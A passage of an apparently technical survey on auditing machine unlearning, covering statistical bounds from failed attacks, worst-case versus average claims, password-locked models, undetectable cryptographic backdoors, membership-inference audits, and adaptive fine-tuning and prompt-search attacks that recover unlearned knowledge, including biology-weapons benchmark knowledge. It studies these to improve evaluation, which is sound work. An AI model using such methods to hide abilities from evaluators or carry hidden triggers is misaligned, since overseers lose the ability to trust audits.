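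The choice of cluster can matter more than the value of ρ. The 320 responses per method came from 40 questions about two fictitious authors, with each question asked in all eight suites. Many of the attacks succeeded, but suppose that all 320 had failed. The bound would then depend on which responses the auditor expected to succeed or fail together:

| Responses that succeed or fail together | Draws | 95% upper bound |
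|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 0.9% |
| All responses to one question | 40 | 7.2% |
| All responses in one suite | 8 | 31% |
| All responses about one author | 2 | 78% |

The right row depends on the claim as well as the correlation. The forget set consisted entirely of the two authors, so a claim about forgetting them involves no sampling of authors, while a claim that the method would also work on other authors rests on a sample of two.

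An auditor with no trustworthy value of ρ can report the bound for several values, as in the table of design effects. Salako and Zhao propose a more formal method, in which the assessor states the probability that the tests are correlated and calculates the lowest confidence in the software consistent with that doubt. In their examples, which give positive correlation a 5% probability, confidence rises at first as tests pass, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. Confidence falls because software with any appreciable failure rate is unlikely to pass a very long run of independent tests but quite likely to pass if the tests are strongly correlated, so a long run without failures becomes evidence of correlation.

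That decline reflects the most pessimistic assumptions the assessor has not ruled out. Preliminary results from Salako and Zhao suggest that it is much milder if the assessor gives some probability to the software having no faults. Still, their explanations for a suspicious run of tests without failures apply directly to unlearning. The tests may have been too easy, or the checker may have missed the failures, as a keyword scorer does when a model reveals a fact without using the expected keywords.

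### Attacks revised after each failure

In some audits, each attack depends on the results of earlier ones. For example, in the English TOFU attacks, a second language model rewrote failed prompts and tried again. The success probability can then change at every step, so there is no single rate to use in the binomial formula.

Let p_t be the probability that attack t succeeds, given everything that happened before it. The probability that all n attacks fail is the product

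(1 − p_1) · (1 − p_2) · … · (1 − p_n)

For a given average of the p_t, this product is largest when the p_t are all equal. Three hundred failures therefore still support a 95% upper bound of 1%, but the bound applies to the average success probability over the attacks the auditor tried. Suppose the first 290 attacks had no chance of success, and the auditor then found a better approach that gave each of the last ten a 25% chance. The average is 0.83%, which is within the bound, and the probability that all 300 attacks fail is 5.6%. The 301st attack might still have a 25% chance of success.

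Auditors who revise their attacks as results come in may also be tempted to use those results to decide when to stop. Under the ordinary formula, an auditor who wants to report a bound below 1% can stop after 299 attacks with no successes. If there is a success, the auditor could continue to 473 attacks and accept one success, or to 628 and accept two. Each of these rules on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out a true rate of 1%. An auditor who tries all three in turn has about a 9% chance, even if the attacks are independent.

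Anytime-valid methods solve the stopping problem. They produce a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each step, that are all correct with 95% probability. The auditor can therefore check the results after each attack and stop at any point. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) derives one for the running average of the p_t. The outcomes need not be independent or have the same success probability.

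The method relies on Ville's inequality. If a quantity starts at 1, never goes below zero, and does not grow on average from one step to the next, the inequality gives it at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Chugg and Ramdas construct such a quantity from the gaps between the observed outcomes and their success probabilities. At each step, the interval excludes any value of the running average that would put the quantity at 20 or more, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true average. This interval is wider than an ordinary one for a sample size fixed in advance. Its width shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log t / t), while the ordinary interval's width shrinks in proportion to √(1/t).

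A confidence sequence, though, describes the average of p_t over the attacks this auditor tried, in the order the auditor's results suggested. It does not predict the next revision. Another attacker who started from a different prompt, or rewrote failures more skilfully, would produce a different sequence of p_t with a different average.

### Still an average over D

Accounting correctly for correlation usually widens the confidence interval, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more, but the interval still describes only the average success rate over D. Suppose an auditor avoids correlation by drawing 100 attack families at random and running one attack from each. If all 100 fail, the 95% upper bound on the average success rate is 3%. That bound is valid, but it is consistent with two families in every hundred succeeding every time. An attacker who knows one of those families can choose it instead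 of drawing at random.

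## Average-case and worst-case claims

An attacker exploits the difference between average-case and worst-case claims about a model by choosing an attack that works instead of drawing one at random, as the auditor did. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against the model.

- **Average-case claim:** the mean of s(a), over attacks drawn from D, is at most p.
- **Worst-case claim:** s(a) is at most p for every attack a in a set A.

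A sampled bound supports the average-case claim because the mean of s(a) over D is p_D. The worst-case claim does not involve D. If it holds, the success rate is at most p however attackers choose among the attacks in A.

An average-case claim limits individual attacks only loosely. If p_D is at most p, then attacks that succeed with probability t or more can make up at most p/t of D. With p at 1%, up to 2% of D could consist of attacks that work half the time. For a single attack to which D gives weight w, the limit is s(a) ≤ p/w. If D spreads its weight evenly over 50 attacks and p_D is 1%, no attack succeeds more than half the time. If D spreads its weight evenly over 100 or more attacks, a p_D of 1% doesn't limit any single attack, because one of them could succeed every time.

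### The steps between the two claims

Several claims fall between a claim about the mean over D and a claim about the most successful of all possible attacks. Each row of this table covers a larger set of attacks than the row above it.

| No attack in this set succeeds more than 1% of the time | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The attacks in the sample | Hundreds of outputs from each one |
| A whole attack family | A test of every member, or a proof that covers the untested ones |
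| Everything within a stated budget | A proof that covers every attack the budget allows |
| All possible attacks | None is possible, unless the claim excludes attacks that supply the knowledge themselves |

Even the claim about sampled attacks takes more work than an ordinary audit. If the auditor runs each attack once, an attack that works half the time has an even chance of being missed. To conclude with 95% confidence that none of 300 attacks succeeds more than 1% of the time, an auditor who divides the error rate equally among them needs 866 failures in a row from each, or about 260,000 outputs. If the model uses greedy decoding, one output per attack is enough. The auditor could then add, also with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of D consists of attacks more successful than the best one in the sample, but an attacker may well use one of those.

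An auditor can at least test many members of a whole family and count the worst result. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every version of the question. For one dataset, they had language models write 15 paraphrases of each question, then asked the unlearned models each paraphrase both alone and after three unrelated questions with answers. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the models' measured accuracy on the forget set by up to 43%.

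It also raised the accuracy of the original model by 31%, so part of the increase comes from having 30 tries to answer. A worst-case score therefore needs to be compared with the score of a retrained model that gets the same number of tries.

Singh and colleagues' own unlearning method, JensUn, scored 0% on this test. That is direct evidence about 30 versions of each question, but people can ask a question in far more ways. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats tests through other routes to the same information as evidence of how robust the forgetting is, not as proof that the information is inaccessible.

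A budget narrows the set of attacks but usually leaves too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. If a team of specialists fails within the budget, as in a burglary test of a safe, that is good evidence that specialists of similar skill would probably fail too, but ruling out every attack within the budget would take a proof.

The claim about all possible attacks is false for every model, including a retrained one, because an attacker can put the answer in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) deals with the prompt version of this problem by considering only "reasonable" prompts, meaning ones that do not themselves provide the ability being tested. For example, a prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator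 but cannot include a French–English dictionary.

Herley's point that attacks can refute security but never confirm it also applies to success rates. The best attack found gives a lower bound on the worst case, which is the success rate of the most successful attack in A, but never an upper bound. For instance, the encyclopedia-style prompts succeeded 95% of the time against the RMU model, so its worst-case rate is at least about 95% if the judge scored them correctly. An auditor who reports the best of many attacks should rerun it on fresh outputs, because the highest of many noisy rates is probably too high.

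### Two models with the same record

Comparing two models proves that random sampling cannot give an upper bound on the worst case. One model is sealed, so no attack succeeds against it. The other is leaky and behaves identically except on a set R of attacks, which always succeed. Let μ be the probability that an attack drawn from D belongs to R.

Imagine that an auditor draws n attacks independently from D and runs the same ones against both models. The two records can differ only if at least one of the draws belongs to R, which happens with probability

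1 − (1 − μ)^n ≤ nμ

Now take any test that flags or passes a model on the basis of its record, and suppose that it flags the sealed model with probability at most α. Whenever no draw belongs to R, the test gives the same verdict on both models. It can therefore flag the leaky model with probability at most

α + nμ

With 300 attacks and a μ of one in a million, nμ is 0.03 percentage points, so a test that wrongly flags the sealed model 5% of the time would flag the leaky model at most 5.03% of the time. An attacker who knows R, however, succeeds against the leaky model every time.

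The sampled bound holds for both models, since p_D is zero for the sealed model and one in a million for the leaky one, both well below the 1% upper bound that 300 failed attacks support. However, the worst-case success rate is 0% for the sealed model and 100% for the leaky one.

A better analysis of the same record would not help, because the argument applies to every possible test. Someone who starts with even odds between the two models and sees 300 failures should lower the odds of the leaky model by only 0.03%. A larger sample of about three million draws would have a 95% chance of hitting R, but a leaky model with a μ of one in a billion would probably still pass.

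Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a version of this result for an evaluator who wants to estimate how much harm a model will do after release. The unsafe model has a trigger, a condition in the input that switches on the harmful behaviour. Triggers make up at most a share ε of the test inputs and at least a share δ of the inputs after release. If L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, then after m random tests the expected error of any estimate, on either the safe or the unsafe model, is at least

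(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

For an attacker who uses only triggers that always work, δ and L are both 1. With an ε of one in a million and 300 tests, the error is at least 25 percentage points. The actual minimum is close to 50 points, because the best guess for an evaluator who cannot tell the models apart is 50%, halfway between 0% and 100%.

Choosing each test based on earlier responses does not always help. In another of Srivastava's constructions, a random function decides which inputs are triggers, so each new input has the same probability ε of being one, whatever the evaluator has learned from the others. The chance of finding a trigger in m tries is at most mε. Real models are less arbitrary and tend to respond similarly to similar prompts. Attackers can therefore use earlier responses to guide their search, and auditors have grounds for smoothness assumptions under which the proof does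 not apply.

Access to the model's internals can also help. If a probe can detect triggers from the model's activations, the number of samples an evaluator needs no longer depends on how rare triggers are in testing. By Srivastava's formula, an evaluator using a probe with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity could estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, from about 62,000 inputs seen after release and as many test inputs. But in an unlearning audit, the relevant inputs after release are the attackers' prompts, which the auditor doesn't have.

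### Passwords and backdoors

Greenblatt and colleagues built models that behave like the leaky one. They trained language models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. An auditor who sampled prompts without the password would have measured the weaker model's performance, no matter how many prompts they sampled.

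Fine-tuning often unlocked the hidden abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on problems from one subject could also unlock others, even when each subject had a different password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no good demonstrations. It did badly on mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct solutions to reward.

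These results concern skills, which a model can show on problems it was not trained on. Training on a forgotten fact can teach the model that fact, so an auditor using the same method on an unlearned model would have to train it on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden by other causes may be harder to unlock, because the training they used made the hidden behaviour unusually prominent. In a toy task, small models that learned the password rule from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

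A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone change a model's output with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents designs for backdoors that evade much stronger tests than random sampling. In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the model on a random sample of past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

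One of their designs uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature and, if so, returns the answer the keyholder wants. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can find even one input on which the altered and original models differ in a feasible amount of time. This holds even for an auditor who can query both models and choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Seeing examples of inputs with valid signatures does not help the auditor make new ones.

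Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights. They did this for two simple kinds of model, one that learns from random features of the input and one with a single hidden layer. They tampered only with the random numbers used in training, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one. A model can therefore be indistinguishable from one that is perfectly robust to small changes in the input, even though every input has a close variant that changes the answer. These proofs do not cover large language models trained in the usual way, but the signature design can be added to any model.

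### Leaks that nobody planted

The two-model proof still applies when a developer unlearns a model in good faith, without planting a password or backdoor. It requires only that a rare set of successful attacks could exist, and unlearning can leave such a set behind by accident.

Password-locked models are trained to perform badly unless the password comes first. Unlearning is closer to the reverse, training a model to perform badly on a particular set of prompts and behave as before on the rest. If the training does not carry over to an unusual way of asking, that way works like a password nobody chose. The paraphrases from Singh and colleagues are consistent with this, since some unlearned models failed the original question but answered another version of it.

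The objection is stronger against very small values of μ. A designer can make a cryptographic trigger as rare as they like, whereas many related prompts can probably elicit leftover knowledge. If a developer had good reason to believe that any leak would affect at least 1% of D, 300 failed attacks would be fairly strong evidence that there was no leak. That reason would have to come from outside the sample, because a leak that affects one attack in a million would still produce 300 failures 99.97% of the time.

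### When a defender can detect the trigger

Some theoretical results are more favourable to defenders. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which the attacker cannot choose the trigger. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers 0 or 1, then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must then build a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must determine which it received.

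The outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may choose from. The VC dimension measures the class's flexibility as the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

To check a suspected trigger, the defender labels a small random sample of inputs with the suspect function and uses the labels to predict the answer on the trigger. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss the altered inputs, so the prediction should match the original function. The defender repeats this with many samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual answer. This works because a backdoor that changes very few answers has to make those answers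 exceptions to the pattern of the others.

A simpler check works for small decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests. If the inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them needs an unusually long series of tests to single them out. The defender can therefore count the tests that the tree applies to the suspected trigger.

An auditor can't use this result to turn 300 failures into a worst-case claim. The defender in the game checks a particular input when someone submits it, while an auditor has to judge the model before attackers have chosen their prompts. The result also requires the trigger to be chosen at random, but someone who searches an unlearned model for a prompt that works is choosing the trigger. Christiano and colleagues note that an attacker with that choice could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

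For very large neural networks, the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers, because these networks have very large VC dimensions. Christiano and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no computationally efficient defence exists for functions complex enough for their workings to be hidden.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on what an attacker can hide through training data alone. It considers attackers who teach a model its trigger rule only through the labels on training examples. If the training procedure can teach the model the rule, a defender can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. The defender needs access to the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

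Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success at installing the backdoor and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together when the secret was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn. The result does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or hidden in the random numbers used in training, like those of Goldwasser and colleagues.

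Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that set off the trigger. An unlearning auditor who has found several successful attacks might similarly learn what they have in common and predict others. An auditor whose 300 attacks all failed has no successful examples to learn from.

### Averages over forgotten items

The average and the worst case can also differ across items in the forget set. If the set contains the home addresses of 1,000 people, an average leak rate of 1% could mean that ten addresses leak every time and the rest never do, in which case unlearning has failed completely for those ten people.

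Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that common tests were hiding differences of this kind. They studied membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, not to recover its content. For unlearning, the attacker has to decide whether the developer trained the model on the example and then unlearned it, or never used it. If unlearning matched retraining perfectly, the attacker could do no better than guess.

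Most earlier evaluations used one decision rule for every example, such as a single threshold on the model's error. But some pictures are easy to classify even for a model that was not trained on them, so a low error suggests that the model was trained on a picture mainly when that picture would otherwise be hard to classify.

U-LiRA, an attack by Hayes and colleagues, uses a separate rule for each example. The attacker trains many "shadow" models that imitate the target. Some are trained on the example and then unlearn it, and others are trained without it. The attacker records how confident each shadow model is in the correct answer for that example and fits a bell curve to each group. The attacker then uses the target model's confidence to judge which group it more closely resembles.

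The main experiment used 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images. Each classifier was copied 40 times, and each copy unlearned a different random selection of 200 images from one class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack were right more than 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the two strongest unlearning methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the single-rule attack, whose accuracy fell below 55%. Judged by the single-rule attack alone, these methods looked successful. The two attacks still ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the single-rule attack, which needs less compute, may be good enough for comparing methods.

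The researchers found a similar problem in PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples and 300 invented ones (random strings, private details, and false or adversarial answers), then unlearned each type separately. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private details or the false answers.

This is partly because developers tune unlearning to an average. SCRUB, one of the strongest methods, stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar images it has never seen. Suppose a retrained model would have an error score of 2 on each of two forgotten images, and the unlearned model scores 1 on one and 3 on the other. The average is still 2, but an attacker who knows that both scores should be 2 can identify both images. Unlearning too much can therefore expose an example, just as unlearning too little can.

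Every unlearning method that Hayes and colleagues tested made some of the forgotten images easier to identify. One method, NegGrad+, also made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) likewise reports increased risk for a small fraction of both forgotten and retained examples.

Hayes and colleagues tried to correct the problem by excluding each example from further unlearning once it looked sufficiently forgotten. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75%. The model's responses to the excluded examples kept changing, probably because unlearning some random strings made it assign low probability to all random strings.

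Although U-LiRA has a separate rule for each example, its overall accuracy is an average. An attack could identify 100 of 1,000 forgotten people with certainty, guess about the other 900 and about 1,000 people who were never in the data, and have an accuracy of only 52.5%. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, by Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, criticises the field for reporting almost nothing but accuracy and recall, which are both averages, when people who ask for deletion care mainly about the worst outcome for themselves. It recommends measuring how many forgotten examples an attack identifies at a very low false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the attack described above would identify about 11% of the forgotten people, compared with 1% for guessing. The paper also found that an unlearning method can withstand the usual simple attack and still fail against a stronger one.

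In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025), Naderloui, Yan and colleagues chose the examples as well as the attack. Random forget sets consist mostly of items that a model barely memorises, so the researchers picked strongly memorised items and mixed them with ordinary items to be forgotten. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their attack identified at least 20% of the targeted images after unlearning with a method based on gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. For seven-word sequences in a language model, the figure reached 54%. Unlearning the memorised items on their own often protected them better. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that in a mixed batch, the averaged update is too weak to remove the most strongly memorised items.

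U-LiRA has since become a standard strong test. *WARP* (2025) calls it "effectively an *adaptive attack*" because its shadow models use the same unlearning method and settings as the model under audit. But it gives only a lower bound on how exposed each item is. Hayes and colleagues note that its bell curves can fit badly if an unlearning method produces confidence scores with two peaks. U-LiRA would then do worse on those items, but a better-fitting attack could still identify them.

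## Adaptive search inside the tested family

Attackers can do better than a sampled bound suggests by using the same kinds of attack that failed for the auditor, such as role-play prompts or fine-tuning runs, and choosing among them with more information. They can adapt to the defence's mechanism by picking attacks that the unlearning method is likely to handle badly. They can also adapt to the particular model by trying many settings on it and keeping the best, or to each response by reading it before writing the next prompt.

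An audit can include one form of adaptation without the others. For example, U-LiRA adapts to the unlearning method but does not choose its queries based on earlier answers. The reworded English TOFU prompts were adapted to responses.

### Trying again

Someone who learns nothing from a failed attack can still repeat it. After n failures, the zero-success bound u satisfies (1 − u)^n = α. If the true rate is u, an attacker who makes m independent draws from D fails every time with probability (1 − u)^m, which equals α^(m/n). The chance of at least one success is therefore

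1 − α^(m/n)

When m equals n, this is 1 − α, however large n is, which is 95% at the usual confidence level. After 300 failures, an auditor can report a bound of 1%, yet an attacker with 300 tries may still have a 95% chance of success. An attacker's chance could be as high as 63% with 100 tries and 9.5% with ten. To show that an attacker with 300 tries has at most a 5% chance, at the same confidence level, the auditor would need about 17,500 failures and no successes.

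These are the highest chances consistent with the audit, and the true ones could be far lower. They also apply only if the attacker can recognise a correct answer. At a 1% rate, 300 tries yield about three correct answers and 297 wrong ones. An attacker can test a password by logging in, but may have no way to check a stranger's birthplace. If the right answer recurs while the wrong ones vary, counting the answers may help identify it, though a model that never saw the data can also repeat a plausible guess.

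The table gives fuller estimates from Reisizadeh and colleagues of the share of TOFU questions with at least one leaking answer. RULE, their unlearning method, samples the model's answers during training and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

| Samples per question | Before unlearning | Retrained | NPO | RULE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.9% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 63.5% | 38.0% | 47.6% | 0.6% |
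| 32 | 79.1% | 50.8% | 62.9% | 1.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 62.2% | 74.5% | 4.1% |

If every question had the same 20.6% leak rate under NPO, eight samples would produce a leak for 84% of the questions, and 128 samples for practically all of them. The measured figures are lower because some questions leak readily and others hardly ever. In the researchers' fitted curve, each doubling of the sample count exposes only about 14% of the questions that have not leaked yet.

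Much of the increase comes from guessing, since the retrained model's scores also rise with more samples. But the gap between that model and NPO grows from 3.7 percentage points with one sample to about 12 with 32, then stays near that level. The researchers scored every answer against the correct one, which an attacker would not have.

RULE is evidence that repeated sampling does not always recover unlearned information. Even with 128 samples, its model gave the right answer far less often than a model that had never seen the data. However, RULE looked for leaks during training in much the same way as it later tested for them, and an attacker might look differently.

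How much repetition helps also depends on how much the outputs vary. On TOFU, extra samples added almost nothing when the sampling settings restricted the model to its most probable tokens. A company that runs the model on its own servers can impose such settings and limit the number of queries, but anyone who holds the weights can choose the settings and sample without limit.

### What feedback adds

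Feedback can shorten a search far more than repetition can. A model might leak only when the prompt ends with a secret sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000^10 possible sequences, so a random guess succeeds about once in 10^47 tries. No auditor could draw enough random samples to find the trigger.

Now suppose the attacker sees a score that rises with each correct token. The attacker tries all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keeps the one that raises the score, and moves on to the second. Ten positions take at most 500,000 tries. This attacker is certain to succeed, even though p_D has not changed.

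How much adaptive search reduces the number of guesses depends on how many tokens must be right before the score rises. If it rises only when two neighbouring tokens are both right, the attacker must search five pairs with 2.5 billion possibilities each, or 12.5 billion in total. If it rises only when all ten are right, the attacker can do no better than guess at random. A backdoor based on a digital signature works this way, because a nearly valid signature has no more effect than a random string.

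Accidental leaks seem unlikely to be so well hidden. A model that partly retains an answer may output part of it, alternate between it and another answer, or assign it a higher probability without producing it. An attacker who can see the output probabilities can measure such changes directly. An attacker with the weights can also compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each input value would affect the probability of the forgotten answer.

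### Short distances in high dimensions

A failed attack can be geometrically close to a successful one. Suppose an auditor attacks a model by adding random noise to an internal activation vector with 4,096 entries, the size used in some popular models with about 8 billion parameters. The noise in each entry follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of the noise averages 4,096, so a typical draw has length about 64.

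Let E be the set of noise vectors that make the model leak, and let μ be the probability that a random draw lands in E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for a given μ below one half, the set that is hardest to get near is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. It follows that the median distance from a random draw to E is at most

−Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

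The formula is easy to check for the half-space. If the model leaks whenever the first entry of the noise exceeds 2.33, then μ is 1%. The first entry is above zero in half of all draws, so half of the draws lie within 2.33 of E. The other 4,095 entries make each draw much longer but don't move it any further from E.

For any other shape with the same μ, at least half of the draws are that close, and 99% lie within 4.65. If μ is one in a billion, the median distance is still at most 6, less than a tenth of the length of a typical draw. With μ that small, an auditor who sampled 300 noise vectors would almost certainly see no leaks.

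Feedback matters here because an attacker without it is unlikely to step in the right direction, even when the distance is short. From a draw that lies 2.33 from the half-space, a random step of length 2.33 typically moves only about 0.04 towards or away from it, because most of the step is in directions that don't change the distance. An attacker with a gradient that points at the boundary can reach the half-space in one step of the same length.

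The setting is idealised because prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, and people who can only type cannot set activations directly. The inequality guarantees that a leaking point exists nearby, but not that anyone can find it. If no noise vector makes the model leak, the inequality does not apply.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared this geometry with the behaviour of real image classifiers. In their worked example, a linear classifier of colour images with 3,072 pixel values misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image. A typical noisy copy is a distance of 5.54 from the original, while the nearest misclassified image is 0.23 away, more than 20 times closer.

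Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but most of those tested came close to the linear prediction. The researchers also made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and used gradients to search for the error nearest each copy. The median distances were already near the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality. One exception was a handwritten-digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, which resisted small, deliberately chosen changes better than an ordinary classifier but did no better on random noise.

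The same study gives a reason to keep sampling at random. Several published defences had appeared to stop adversarial examples only because they disrupted the gradients that attackers used. None of them improved accuracy under random noise, so a simple noise test would have cast doubt on them much earlier.

### The re-evaluation of TAR

The most detailed example from unlearning is from December 2024, when Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences for models with published weights. One was TAR, whose developers had unlearned knowledge related to biological weapons from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then trained the model to withstand fine-tuning. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. The unlearned model scored about 25%, and its developers said it resisted fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

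Qi and colleagues first repeated three of the developers' attacks. They used the published model, the developers' code and the original settings, and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. For each attack, the best of the five new runs exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning.

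The original results were accurate, since they lay within the range of the new runs. But each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. If a fine-tuning attack works with one seed in five, a single run has an 80% chance of failing, while an attacker who tries five different seeds has a 67% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then test each resulting model on questions with known answers and keep the best.

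The second defence, RepNoise, aims to stop a model from learning to answer harmful requests. Its developers' code fed in the training examples in a fixed order and always took the model's most probable output, so every run gave the same result, and repeating the evaluation unchanged would never have revealed a more harmful one. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, at two of the tested learning rates the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

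Small changes in the software and settings also overturned reported results. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training program with a widely used standard one and kept the main settings the same, attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently. The auditor's choice of program affected the outcome but was not in the list of attack settings.

The researchers then adapted an attack to TAR's mechanism. They plotted the training loss during the attacks that TAR had resisted and saw it jump in the first few steps, which suggested that the defence worked by making early training unstable. They designed a learning-rate schedule to avoid this instability, and the attack that used it recovered most of the model's accuracy every time. The new attack was still ordinary fine-tuning, with the same data and number of steps as one of the original attacks.

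These attacks trained the model on biology texts from the forget set, so they could have taught it the answers again. To check, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the retain set, which covers the knowledge TAR was supposed to preserve. This also recovered much of the lost accuracy. For RepNoise, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour. Both results are strong evidence that the defences had left the underlying abilities in place.

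One failure required no fine-tuning. The first published version of TAR's model scored about 25% when the researchers gave it the benchmark's plain question format and read off the most probable answer letter. When they used the model's normal chat format and extracted its choice from the full written answer, accuracy rose above 45%. A second version, trained on corrected data, did not have this weakness, but it often responded to harmless biology questions with garbled text.

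The main result in the TAR paper also hid a weakness that the paper's own tests had found. It was an average over 28 test attacks, 20 of which used the same approach on the same dataset. Two of the 28 used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and these largely broke the defence. Two attacks have little effect on such an average. If, for example, they raised accuracy to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the mean would be 27.5%, but an attacker would choose LoRA and reach 60%.

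Qi and colleagues studied two defences and accept that such methods may still make attacks harder or prevent harmless fine-tuning from accidentally removing a safeguard. Their results also do not show how an unlearned model would fare if its developers had tested it this thoroughly from the start.

### Prompts revised after each answer

Attackers who can only send prompts can also search. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) had one language model write attack prompts and a judge model score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it leaked. The first model then rewrote the highest-scoring prompts. The search stopped at the first success or after five rounds, trying up to 4,220 prompts per question.

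They compared this with asking each question once and with drawing 1,000 outputs without revising the prompt. The table shows the share of 400 TOFU questions for which each approach found a leak, using models unlearned with other researchers' methods. IdkDPO trains a model to answer "I don't know", and GradDiff combines training in reverse on the forget set with ordinary training on the rest.

| Method | One direct question | 1,000 outputs | Search with feedback |
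|---|---|---|---|
| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

IdkDPO produced no leaks in 400 direct questions, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.75% on the average leak rate of those questions. The search found a leak for 22% of them. The two results are compatible because the bound describes one plain attempt per question, while the search made thousands of attempts with varied wording.

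The comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, because the search also had about four times as many attempts and could vary its wording. It used 1,500 of its prompts in the first round, when the only feedback was the score of the original question. In a smaller test against SimNPO, a search with few rounds of many prompts recovered 47.5% of the answers, while one with more rounds of fewer prompts recovered 51%. Most successes came early. Variety in the prompts therefore probably explains much of the gain. A fairer comparison would give 4,220 differently worded prompts to an attacker who receives no scores.

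The model that wrote the search prompts could also see the hidden answer, which most attackers could not. It was instructed not to reveal that answer, but in one published example, where the answer was that an author grew up in Karachi, the revised prompts mentioned her childhood there. The unlearned model had already named the city in reply to the original question, and the judge had wrongly scored that reply as safe. The study has no results for a retrained model, so it cannot show how many of the recovered answers were guesses.

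On 100 questions from WMDP-Bio, the search raised the success rate against one model from 32% to 93%. The same concern is more serious there because the prompt writer saw the probability of each option and had instructions to push the model towards the correct one. A model without the relevant knowledge might be just as easy to steer. Running the same search towards a wrong option would show how much of the 93% came from steering.

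Even with these reservations, the results from Rybak and colleagues give auditors a reason not to use standard scores to predict what a search will find. NPO and SimNPO scored similarly on the usual forgetting measures for both benchmarks. Under search, NPO leaked less than SimNPO on TOFU (36% against 60%) but more on WMDP-Bio (60% against 33%).

### Longer training and better settings

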